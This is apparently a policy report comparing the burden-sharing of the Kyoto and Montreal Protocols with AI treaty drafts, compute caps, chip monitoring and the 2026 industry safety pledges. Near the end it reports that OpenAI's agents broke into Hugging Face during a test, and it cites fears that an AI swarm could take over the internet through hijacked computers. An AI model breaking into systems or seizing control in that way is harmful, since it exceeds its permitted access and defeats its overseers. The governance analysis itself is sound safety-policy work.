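*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) is the first comparison, based on final data, of countries' emissions with their targets for 2008 to 2012. It covers the 36 countries that took part fully. Twenty-seven met their targets domestically. The other nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, together exceeded theirs by about 1 per cent of all capped emissions and covered the difference with credits. Shishlov and colleagues concluded that all 36 complied.

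Ukraine, which was at war, was a partial exception, though its failure was one of bookkeeping. It needed to hand in about two billion units, each worth a tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. It held about four billion but missed the November 2015 deadline, according to Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* (2015).

Together, the 36 countries beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, about a fifth of their base-year emissions. Most of this margin came from what critics call hot air. Factories across the former Soviet bloc had closed in the early 1990s, and emissions there had fallen by some 2.2 billion tonnes a year before anyone signed the protocol. The margin was also larger because the group did not include the United States and Canada, which both emitted more than their targets allowed. Subtracting these effects from the margin gives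 four cases.

| Case | Result against the group's target, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 2.4 better |
| Without hot air | 0.2 better |
| With the United States and Canada taking part | 1.4 better |
| Without hot air and with both countries taking part | 0.8 worse |

The fourth case is the only one in which the rich countries would have had to do more than they did. *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, supports this. It puts the shortfall at 1.2 billion tonnes, excluding credits for forests and other land use, which were worth about 0.4 billion. The financial crisis also helped the group, since emissions in developed countries fell by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009.

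Morel and Shishlov describe the binding nature of the protocol as "rather limited and virtual in practice". A country that exceeded its allowance had to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30 per cent, but it could avoid this penalty by declining a target for that period, which left no allowance to deduct from.

They rate the reporting system more highly. Each country with a target submitted an annual emissions inventory, outside experts reviewed the inventories, and a central log checked each transfer of units between national registries. This let everyone see the surplus and the overshoots. The log stopped operating on 31 March 2026.

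### How a 1990 baseline rewarded past polluters

A percentage cut from past emissions gives the largest allowance to the country that polluted most. Suppose three countries have ten million people each. The first two must cut emissions to 5 per cent below their 1990 levels, while the third, like Russia under the Protocol, may return to its 1990 level.

| Country | Emissions in 1990 (million tonnes) | Emissions when it signs | Yearly allowance | Allowance per person | What it must do |
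|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frugal | 60 | 60 | 57 | 5.7 tonnes | Cut 3 million tonnes |
| Wasteful | 200 | 200 | 190 | 19 tonnes | Cut 10 million tonnes |
| Collapsed | 200 | 140 | 200 | 20 tonnes | Nothing, and it can sell 60 million tonnes |

The wasteful country has the larger cut to make, but it keeps the right to emit more than three times as much per person. Its cut may also be easier, because it has old plants to replace and waste to remove. Japan had become more efficient after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and its officials complained that a 1990 baseline gave the country no credit for that. Germany's baseline included East German factories that soon closed, and Britain's baseline year came before its power companies switched from coal to gas.

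Russia and Ukraine resembled the third country. By November 2015 the bound countries held more than 13 billion surplus units, 5.8 billion of them Russian, according to Carbon Pulse. Western governments wanted to cancel the surplus. Eastern governments replied that the reductions were real, whatever had caused them. In 2012 the parties agreed that owners could carry their surplus into the second period, but that a buyer could use purchased surplus for no more than 2.5 per cent of its own allocation. The EU, Japan and four other countries promised to buy none.

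Negotiators in 1997 knew about the surplus and expected the United States to buy much of it, so it partly served as payment to Russia and Ukraine for accepting targets. When the United States refused to join, the surplus remained but lost most of its value as payment.

A limit on AI chips would raise the same problem if negotiators chose a convenient past year as the baseline. A state that had since scrapped many old chips could claim the reduction as a contribution, or buy new chips in their place. Counting the stock on the day of signature would prevent that, but the leader would still get the largest allowance. The Montreal Protocol dealt with the leader's advantage better by counting poorer countries from a later year.

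### Emissions outside the limits

World emissions grew by 37 per cent between 1990 and 2010, according to Morel and Shishlov. The 36 countries with working targets produced only 24 per cent of the world total in 2010. Including the United States and Canada would have raised the share to 39 per cent, still less than half.

Those figures give a rough estimate of the exempt countries' emissions. If world emissions were 100 in 1990, they were 137 in 2010, and the 38 countries on the original list accounted for about 53 of that. Those countries' emissions had fallen by a tenth, from about 59. The exempt countries' emissions therefore doubled, from about 41 to about 84. Their share of the total rose from two-fifths to three-fifths, so the Senate's forecast had been cautious.

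Growth in China and India explains most of this, and it would have happened without any protocol. The limits themselves may also have driven emissions abroad, an effect economists call carbon leakage. For example, a steel plant in a country with a limit pays more for energy or permits and loses orders to a plant in a country without one, so emissions move with the orders. If the second plant burns dirtier coal, total world emissions can rise.

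Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, looked for carbon leakage in trade between 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. For every trade flow, they estimated the carbon dioxide released in making the goods, including upstream emissions such as those from generating the electricity used to make steel. They compared pairs of countries before and after ratification.

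| Who had a Kyoto target | Average growth in the carbon embodied in imports, 1997–2000 to 2004–2007 |
|---|---|
| The importer only | 28% |
| Both or neither | 15% |
| The exporter only | 1% |

The pattern fits leakage, but countries choose whether to accept a target, and those that do may differ in other ways. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore controlled for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year, such as a recession or a change of government, and for lasting features of each pair of trading countries, such as distance. After these adjustments, a country with a target imported about 8 per cent more carbon from countries without one than it would have otherwise, and the imports were about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive. The effect was robust in at least five of the 12 industries, among them metals, paper, and minerals such as cement. They found no effect in textiles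 or wood.

The estimate could be too low or too high. It takes into account only whether a country ratified, not how strict its policies were, which probably makes the effect look smaller. But China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, just as most governments were ratifying, and the method accounts for a general rise in Chinese exports but not for a rise particularly in exports to Europe. The 8 per cent increase in the carbon content of some imports also does not show what share of the rich countries' emissions savings was lost. Earlier computer models had put that share anywhere from 5 to 130 per cent.

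In a second study, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), Aichele and Felbermayr measured the emissions caused by what a country consumes, wherever those emissions occur. They found that a Kyoto target reduced emissions at home by about 7 per cent but left this footprint unchanged. To isolate the target's effect, they used membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for a country's willingness to join treaties. This works only if the court's members do not differ from other countries in any other way that affects emissions. In their 2011 paper, they had warned that such assumptions can't be tested.

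Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations' Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods* gave a larger figure in 2011, reporting that imports from developing countries had cancelled the rich countries' cuts three times over. That figure covers all growth in imports since 1990, most of which came from cheap labour and falling trade costs. Morel and Shishlov also found that industry in the western countries with targets produced slightly more in 2010 than in 1990 while emitting a fifth less, so factories moving abroad cannot explain the whole decline in emissions. Some leakage happened, but probably less than the protocol's critics believed.

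### The Montreal Protocol's delay and fund

Ten years before Kyoto, governments had handled a similar problem by binding both rich and developing countries, on different schedules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries cut first and, after two rounds of amendments, had to stop using CFCs almost entirely by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years, but then had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010.

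Developing countries also had a later baseline. They measured their cuts from their average use in 1995 to 1997, with a ceiling per person, while rich countries measured theirs from 1986. Developing countries could therefore expand their use first and make their cuts from a higher level.

In 1990 the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra cost of switching to substitutes. Seven countries from each group sit on its executive committee, and any decision put to a vote needs a majority in both groups. China and India, which had stayed out of the protocol, joined in 1991 and 1992 respectively.

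The Montreal Protocol discouraged leakage by banning trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join. A company could still move its factory to such a country, but it could not sell its CFCs back to the main markets.

The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, nine years before it voted 95 to 0 against a treaty that exempted developing countries. Montreal's binding duties on all countries surely helped it pass. But only a small number of companies made CFCs, the largest American producer expected to sell substitutes, and Americans stood to avoid a great many skin cancers. The whole economy, by contrast, depended on coal and oil. Giving developing countries more time and a fund to help them comply made Montreal fairer and harder to attack, but those terms would not have made it cheap to give up coal.

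Climate negotiators changed approach with the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which every country makes a pledge but chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Finke notes that the United States has twice used the withdrawal clause, and that only 57 of 194 parties had filed their new pledges by September 2025, seven months after they were due.

### Leader-only limits on AI

The case for limiting AI only in the leading states is as easy to state as the case for Kyoto. Their companies create most of the risk and earn most of the money, and these states can best afford to stop. Kenya's government, for example, would find little to object to in a cap that bound only the United States and China.

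Kyoto's history suggests that the objection would come from inside the leading states, where voters would see a domestic industry give something up while a foreign one did not. A cap on the United States alone would revive the Byrd-Hagel argument almost unchanged, with China only months behind in AI. A joint cap on the United States and China would be much easier to defend, because the two have most of the world's AI computing power, whereas the countries with working Kyoto targets produced only a quarter of world emissions. Even so, the Senate might not ratify it.

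High coverage at the start may not last, however. A steel company needs years to move a plant, while an AI company could place its next data centre in a state outside the agreement, run it from California and sell the results over the internet. Statisticians can estimate the carbon embodied in steel as it passes through ports, but customs officers would record nothing when an engineer in San Francisco used a computer in the Gulf. A limit that applied to the company instead of the building would close part of this gap, though a foreign owner could still buy the company or its engineers' work.

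Finke considers a related case, in which a country outside a compute cap obtains enough chips to train at the limit. He recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken. This would reassure the leaders, but an outsider could then end the agreement by ordering chips.

The obvious defence is to refuse chips to countries that stay outside, much as the Montreal parties refused to trade in CFCs with non-members. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on high-emission steel because few companies can make advanced chips. But lagging states fear such a ban. The Montreal ban came with a ten-year delay, a fund and open membership, so an outsider could escape it by joining and receive money for doing so. A chip embargo without similar terms would widen the gap in chips even while the leaders held back.

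Ozone depletion and AI also call for different timing. Poor countries needed ten years because they had to buy cheap refrigerators and had no substitute chemicals of their own, and the ozone layer could tolerate the wait. If the danger of AI lies in a single very capable model, a ten-year exemption for lagging states would allow someone to build it. A delay might work for rules on inspection or commercial use, but a ban on the most dangerous training runs would have to cover everyone from the first day. Fairness would then depend more on what the lagging states received in return.

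### The six questions

| Question | Kyoto Protocol | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | 38 industrialised countries on paper, 36 in practice | Rich countries first, then everyone |
| From what baseline? | Mostly 1990 | 1986 for rich countries, 1995 to 1997 for the others |
| By what date? | Average of 2008 to 2012 | 1996 for rich countries, 2010 for the others (CFCs) |
| Who can check? | Expert reviewers, using each country's own inventories | Each country reports its production and trade |
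| What follows a default? | A deduction from the next allowance, plus 30 per cent | Help to comply, then possible loss of treaty privileges |
| What do the others get? | No limits, some investment and an adaptation fund | Ten more years, payment of extra costs and half the votes on the fund |

Canada's exit shows why the third and fifth rows belong together. The protocol measured performance only once, at the end of five years, and allowed withdrawal on twelve months' notice, so a government that expected to fail could withdraw before it was measured. In an AI treaty, monthly or quarterly checks would make this much harder, and a state that gave notice could remain liable for any limit it had already exceeded.

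## Who carries the burden in published AI treaty drafts

Governments have signed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024, and it does not cap training. The drafts that would cap training come from researchers and campaigners. No state has adopted any of them, but they specify who must stop training, who inspects and who votes.

The fullest draft is the agreement that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. Its fifteen articles aim to prevent superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafters think the halt in development might have to last for decades. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same technical articles but very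 different voting rules.

### What would stop on the first day

The MIRI agreement sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without telling the authorities.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run and wait for approval.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train.
- Developers may train an existing model further, but with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

The ban's compute limit is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. American and Chinese companies would have to abandon their next models as soon as the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their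 plan.

A limit on compute alone would weaken every year. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year, so a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train now could be matched with 10²⁴ in about two years. The agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread over many sites, better AI chips and better ways of making them. It does not restrict research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis.

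The limits on chip research would stop Nvidia and TSMC at the front of the field, while Chinese chipmakers, who are behind, could be barred from catching up. The treaty's research office could avoid this by deciding that repeating what TSMC already does is not an "advancement", but the article leaves this unclear.

The older *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have placed a heavier burden on the leaders. It proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but also banned the possession and use of any system above it, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which had taken more than ten times as much compute. The MIRI agreement lets owners go on using such models. The stated reason is that many developers have released their models' weights, so nobody could stop people from running them. That reason does not apply to the closed models that the leading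 companies run on their own servers and sell.

Miotti and Akash Wasil also wanted the leading nations to move first. In *Taking control* (2023), they urged the United States and the United Kingdom to cap training at home immediately. They proposed that the first country to do so would then draft a treaty for the rest. Including the United Kingdom now looks odd, since China is the second leading state.

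Other proposals would not stop anyone on the first day. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and found compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Under their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty, government AI safety institutes would choose the threshold and test each model above it during development. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to pause the model's development. How much the leading states gave up would depend on the institutes' judgements.

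Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building part of the limit into hardware, using on-chip meters that are still years away. Unless engineers could retrofit the chips already in American and Chinese data centres, the limit would first affect buyers of new chips.

### How the monitoring would work

Article V of the MIRI agreement would require states to inventory clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and to place them in declared facilities. Owners would have to report their chips, and officials would compare the reports with chipmakers' sales records. Each state would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

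Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. That number also fits the training thresholds, because an owner of 16 chips could reach 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When the drafters expect states to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
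| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last row conflicts with Article V, which allows 120 days for clusters that the drafters expect to take until the second year. A state could miss the deadline in good faith, and its rivals could not easily tell whether it was cheating.

Inspectors would then have to find out whether the owners were training new models or running existing ones. With present methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does. If inspectors insisted on slow connections between the chips, a cluster could still answer users' questions but could not carry out a large training run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and make operators declare their jobs. They could rerun some of those jobs to check. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner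 would have to switch the chips off.

For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer hands over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. It may use only training techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must agree in writing before the run begins. The treaty's technical staff can later ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause. These rules apply in every member state, so a university in São Paulo would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspector to train a modest Portuguese-language model.

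Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and a plant that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Article VII permits more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, since armed forces and intelligence agencies would otherwise resist. The leading states presumably have the biggest military data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement could suffer if other states saw these differences as unfair.

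### What owners keep

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Small clusters would often have to move to a monitored site, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. This would be a minor inconvenience for Microsoft, but a country whose chips are scattered among a dozen universities would have to build a monitored site or rent space in one.

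The drafters considered closing chip factories and destroying existing chips. That would slow a violator trying to build a dangerous model, but they judged that the benefit did not clearly outweigh the drawbacks. The agreement also exempts existing models, so OpenAI could keep selling the current versions of ChatGPT.

The agreement also lets its governing council cap the world's yearly output of AI chips at a level that allows for replacement and "modest expansion". Such a cap would make it harder for a latecomer to build up a stock.

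### Who governs

The MIRI agreement puts an Executive Council in charge, made up at first of the United States and China. Each can veto the technical body's decisions. Amendments take effect when the Council agrees on them. Other members may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

The technical body must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China, but has no such duty to anyone else. Each challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, needs the Council's approval by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. The two could still use their intelligence services to watch each other, but most members have no intelligence services of comparable scale.

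Scher and colleagues defend this design on the practical grounds that no agreement can work without the two countries and that a small council can adjust a threshold quickly as the technology changes. They expect that other states with enough power or leverage might join. By May 2026 that expectation had narrowed, and MIRI's *Summary* described a Council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China.

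The draft that accompanies the book gives everyone else far better terms. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region. Each member has one vote and none has a veto, so the ten elected members could outvote the other five. A simple majority can order an inspection in the United States or China. All parties vote each year on policy and the budget. If the agency does not answer a developer's request to train within 30 days, the developer may go ahead. The agency keeps what it learns about the run private unless it finds a violation, which it reports to every party.

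Both texts have the same training thresholds and nearly the same inspections, so the technical design did not require the two vetoes. Politics might require them, because the American Senate and the Chinese leadership would each hesitate to join a body whose elected members could order inspectors into American or Chinese laboratories. A body with the vetoes would be weaker, but it would at least include the two states that matter most.

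Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would only require the parties to "engage in good-faith negotiations" to create an agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a similar commitment on nuclear disarmament, which has still not been achieved, so the agency might also have been long delayed. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on national safety institutes, which by early 2025 existed mainly in rich countries. China had no official one, though researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

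### What other members receive

A state that joined the MIRI agreement could own supervised AI chips and could normally buy them from other members. The United States and China would pay the agreement's regular budget, while under the If Anyone Builds It draft all parties would pay on a scale derived from the UN's.

Every transfer of chip-making machines needs the consent of both Council members, who must weigh the risk that the buyer will later leave the agreement. India could not buy a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, unless both the United States and China agreed. The rule also constrains the United States, since China could block a Dutch sale to a plant in Arizona.

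No article of the MIRI agreement promises anyone money, computing time or models. In a post about states that stay out, MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and offering poorer members technical help and cost-sharing. These would be real benefits, but the agreement does not guarantee them, which makes them a weaker promise than the Montreal Protocol's fund.

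The other drafts offer no more. Miotti's Article VII commits parties to work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally. A reader in the online discussion *international treaty for global compute caps* worried that even this might put some countries off. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising ways to attract signatories, but their treaty provides for neither, and their review excludes global inequality.

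### What happens to states that stay out

Under the MIRI agreement, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to a non-member. Sales of other advanced chips, made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, would need the technical body's permission. These include the processors in phones and many cars. A non-member could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though the drafters mention cutting off that access too, along with access to models.

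MIRI's draft would also ban imports of AI services from non-members and limit their supply of raw materials. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest.

If a member has credible evidence that any state is working towards superintelligence, Article XII lets that member sabotage the project, seize the chips or attack the site, normally after trying sanctions and similar pressure. Other members may not retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

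Article II broadens this power by presuming that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the limits is trying to create superintelligence. On paper, a non-member that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 took, could become a target.

The drafters cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran wanted the 2026 NPT review conference to condemn attacks of this kind, and Pakistan's foreign minister would probably be less reassured by the example than the drafters are.

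They argue for coercion because a partial halt would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Any state can avoid the penalties by joining.

Nuclear history only partly supports this argument. The drafters admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, and a treaty that cannot survive one failure needs more reliable enforcement than that. Their argument about supply is stronger, because a state cut off from TSMC and from ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, would need many years to replace them.

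Scholefield and colleagues describe a milder scheme by Robert Trager and others that does not involve air strikes. States with certified AI regulation would restrict trade in AI products with states that lack it, similar to the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders.

| | MIRI agreement (2025) | Book's draft (2025) | Miotti's cap (2023) | Conditional treaty (2025) | Compute "pause button" (2025) |
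|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops on the first day | Anyone training above 10²⁴ FLOP | The same | The same, plus owners and users of larger existing models | Nobody, until an institute finds unacceptable risk | Anyone above an agreed limit |
| Who gives up only a future option | States that have never trained at that size | The same | The same | States with no model above the threshold | States without large clusters |
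| Chips already held | Owners keep them under inspection | The same | Owners keep them; states declare large stocks | Owners keep them; cloud firms report use | A registry tracks them |
| Who governs | The United States and China, each with a veto | Fifteen states, one vote each | An agency to be negotiated | National safety institutes | Left to the treaty that adopts it |
| What other parties receive | The right to hold and buy supervised chips | The same, and a vote | A good-faith promise to share benefits | No specific benefit | Left to the treaty that adopts it |
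| Non-parties | Chip embargo, sanctions, possible attack | The same | Parties report suspected projects to the Security Council | No set penalty | Export controls |

### Does one threshold for everyone treat all alike?

The drafters' best argument for a uniform limit is that the danger is the same whoever builds the system. A superintelligence that escaped control in Nairobi would be as deadly as one that escaped in California. On this view, latecomers could not have the extra years to comply that the Montreal Protocol allowed developing countries.

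The argument also counts against sharing frontier research, the most valuable thing the leaders could share. *Taking control* included an international laboratory that alone could train above the cap, and other authors have proposed similar bodies. Such a laboratory might give lagging states a share in frontier research. But the reader who doubted Miotti's benefits clause thought exempting a laboratory from the cap was a very bad idea, since nobody knows how to build a system above the cap safely. Scholefield and colleagues also reject the exemption.

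A uniform threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would come close to stopping only the leaders today and everyone else later. A threshold of 10²⁴ would restrain the leaders more, but it would also stop several middle powers on the same day. A developer can reach 10²⁴ FLOP with 1,000 H100s in twelve days, which would cost less than a million dollars at 2025 rental prices. Mistral in France and a state institute in the United Arab Emirates have already trained models above that level, and India's public pool of AI chips is large enough to do so.

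The limit would start to affect Kenya or Barbados later, as the same money bought more computing power each year. The leaders would still be running models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, a hundred times the compute that a newcomer could ever use. The research limits add to this disadvantage, because a state with few chips can catch up only by training more efficiently, which the limits forbid.

How well the drafters' argument answers this charge depends on how dangerous models just above the limit are. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might kill everyone, a lagging state loses nothing worth having by forgoing it, and benefits as much as any other state when the leaders stop. But Scher and colleagues say they set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a margin. Some of what lagging states would give up is therefore harmless and useful. The technical body could allow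 exceptions, for example for medical technology, but the United States or China could veto them.

### Enforcement inside China

ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan calls for national laws to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, followed by a treaty with an international commission and a joint laboratory. It is coherent if each country that signs acts as a unit and wants what its leaders agreed to. It offers much less on the officials and companies inside China that would have to carry out the treaty.

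Chinese provinces compete for investment, and their leaders win promotion partly by attracting it. Many provinces have put public money into data centres. Under any of these drafts, the officials who approved those projects would have to count the chips, report them and perhaps send some elsewhere.

China tried something similar in 2021 when it banned Bitcoin mining, which also relies on racks of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The large mines closed within months, but by early 2022 researchers at Cambridge University estimated that about a fifth of the world's mining was in China again, much of it hidden. China's leaders would pay more attention to an AI treaty than they did to Bitcoin. Even so, the episode fits the MIRI timetable, in which authorities find the largest sites at once and the small ones after years.

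Smuggled chips are a harder case. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have entered China illegally. If Beijing declared them within 120 days, it would reveal how badly American export controls had failed and who had evaded them, and Article V offers no amnesty. Hiding them would break the agreement at its first deadline.

The agreement also depends on whistleblowers. It forbids members to punish them and requires members to offer them asylum. Whatever the treaty promised, an engineer in Shenzhen who told a foreign inspector about a secret state project would be taking a much greater risk than most American engineers would. Beijing would probably learn more from American insiders than Washington would from Chinese ones, and Washington would probably demand more intrusive inspections to compensate.

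### The six questions

Under the MIRI agreement, the answers for the two leaders differ from the answers for everyone else.

| Question | The United States and China | Every other member |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Both; each needs the other's approval for mid-sized runs | All; each needs the approval of both leaders |
| From what baseline? | The chips and models they hold when it takes effect | The same rule, applied to far less |
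| By what date? | At once for large training runs, 120 days for chips | The same |
| Who can check? | Each other, with all the technical body's information | The technical body and the two leaders; others may request inspections |
| What follows a default? | Pressure from the other leader; either can veto a Council finding | Lost chips, sanctions, possibly attack |
| What do the others get? | Not applicable | The leaders' halt and the right to buy chips, but no vote or fund |

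Kenya could ask for an inspection of a data centre in Nevada and would have a say in choosing the inspectors, but the inspection could go ahead only if the United States agreed.

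## What AI companies and governments offered in 2026

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies and the presidents of the two leading states offered far less than the treaties drafted by researchers would require. Nobody agreed to a cap on training runs or gave up any chips. The offers were voluntary company promises, US domestic rules and a few understandings between governments. Almost none of these offers would let a foreign government check an American company.

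### The employees' statement

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that their industry might be close to automating its own research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It had 1,134 signatories by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

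The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research deliberately. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their request binds nobody, including their own employers. They wanted to be able to slow down later, which is not yet possible because the on-chip meters and cryptographic proofs that a cap would need are still at the research stage. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, said that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

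### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, by making a commitment on behalf of his own company. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically. The second was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

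In January, Dario Amodei thought a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, notes that he now calls for one. Puel considers this the first time a laboratory has committed itself to unilateral measures, but calls the measures modest.

Under what Amodei calls pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

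1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and work out how to verify them.

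The evaluators in the first step would have offices, badges and company laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI has made the same commitment. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors stationed inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the state and can use its powers, while these evaluators would come from private groups such as METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. They would need the company's permission to be there unless governments made access compulsory, as Amodei wants.

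The second step needs government help because rivals who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. It is the only step that would limit anyone's progress, and it covers only companies in democracies. A state with no frontier company has no part in any of the three steps.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and writes that companies could gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". So the leaders would slow down somewhat but keep the same lead over everyone else. In a policy paper on the year 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already hold a substantial lead in compute and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A reader in Beijing would very likely see the two texts as connected.

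The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had objected two days earlier. He and Amodei spoke at the same San Francisco conference on 15 September, where Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

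Huang treats safety as an engineering problem. He argued that a company that doubts its system should fix it before release, but that the industry should not slow down, and that existing product liability law is enough to punish defects. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, so he had an obvious interest, though that does not make him wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported Amodei's call but said it was dangerous for companies to promise to slow down only if their rivals did. Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese account of the event, reports both positions and adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had talked privately for weeks and had begun to discuss a permanent safety body for the industry.

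### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being his administration's name for all AI. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control, set out in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

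- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they enter computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

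| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a board committee on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company chooses and presumably pays its auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board.

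Nothing in the four layers limits the size of a training run, the number of chips or the speed of progress. Huang signed two weeks after arguing against a slowdown, which suggests that the Accord would do little to slow anyone. The same day, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

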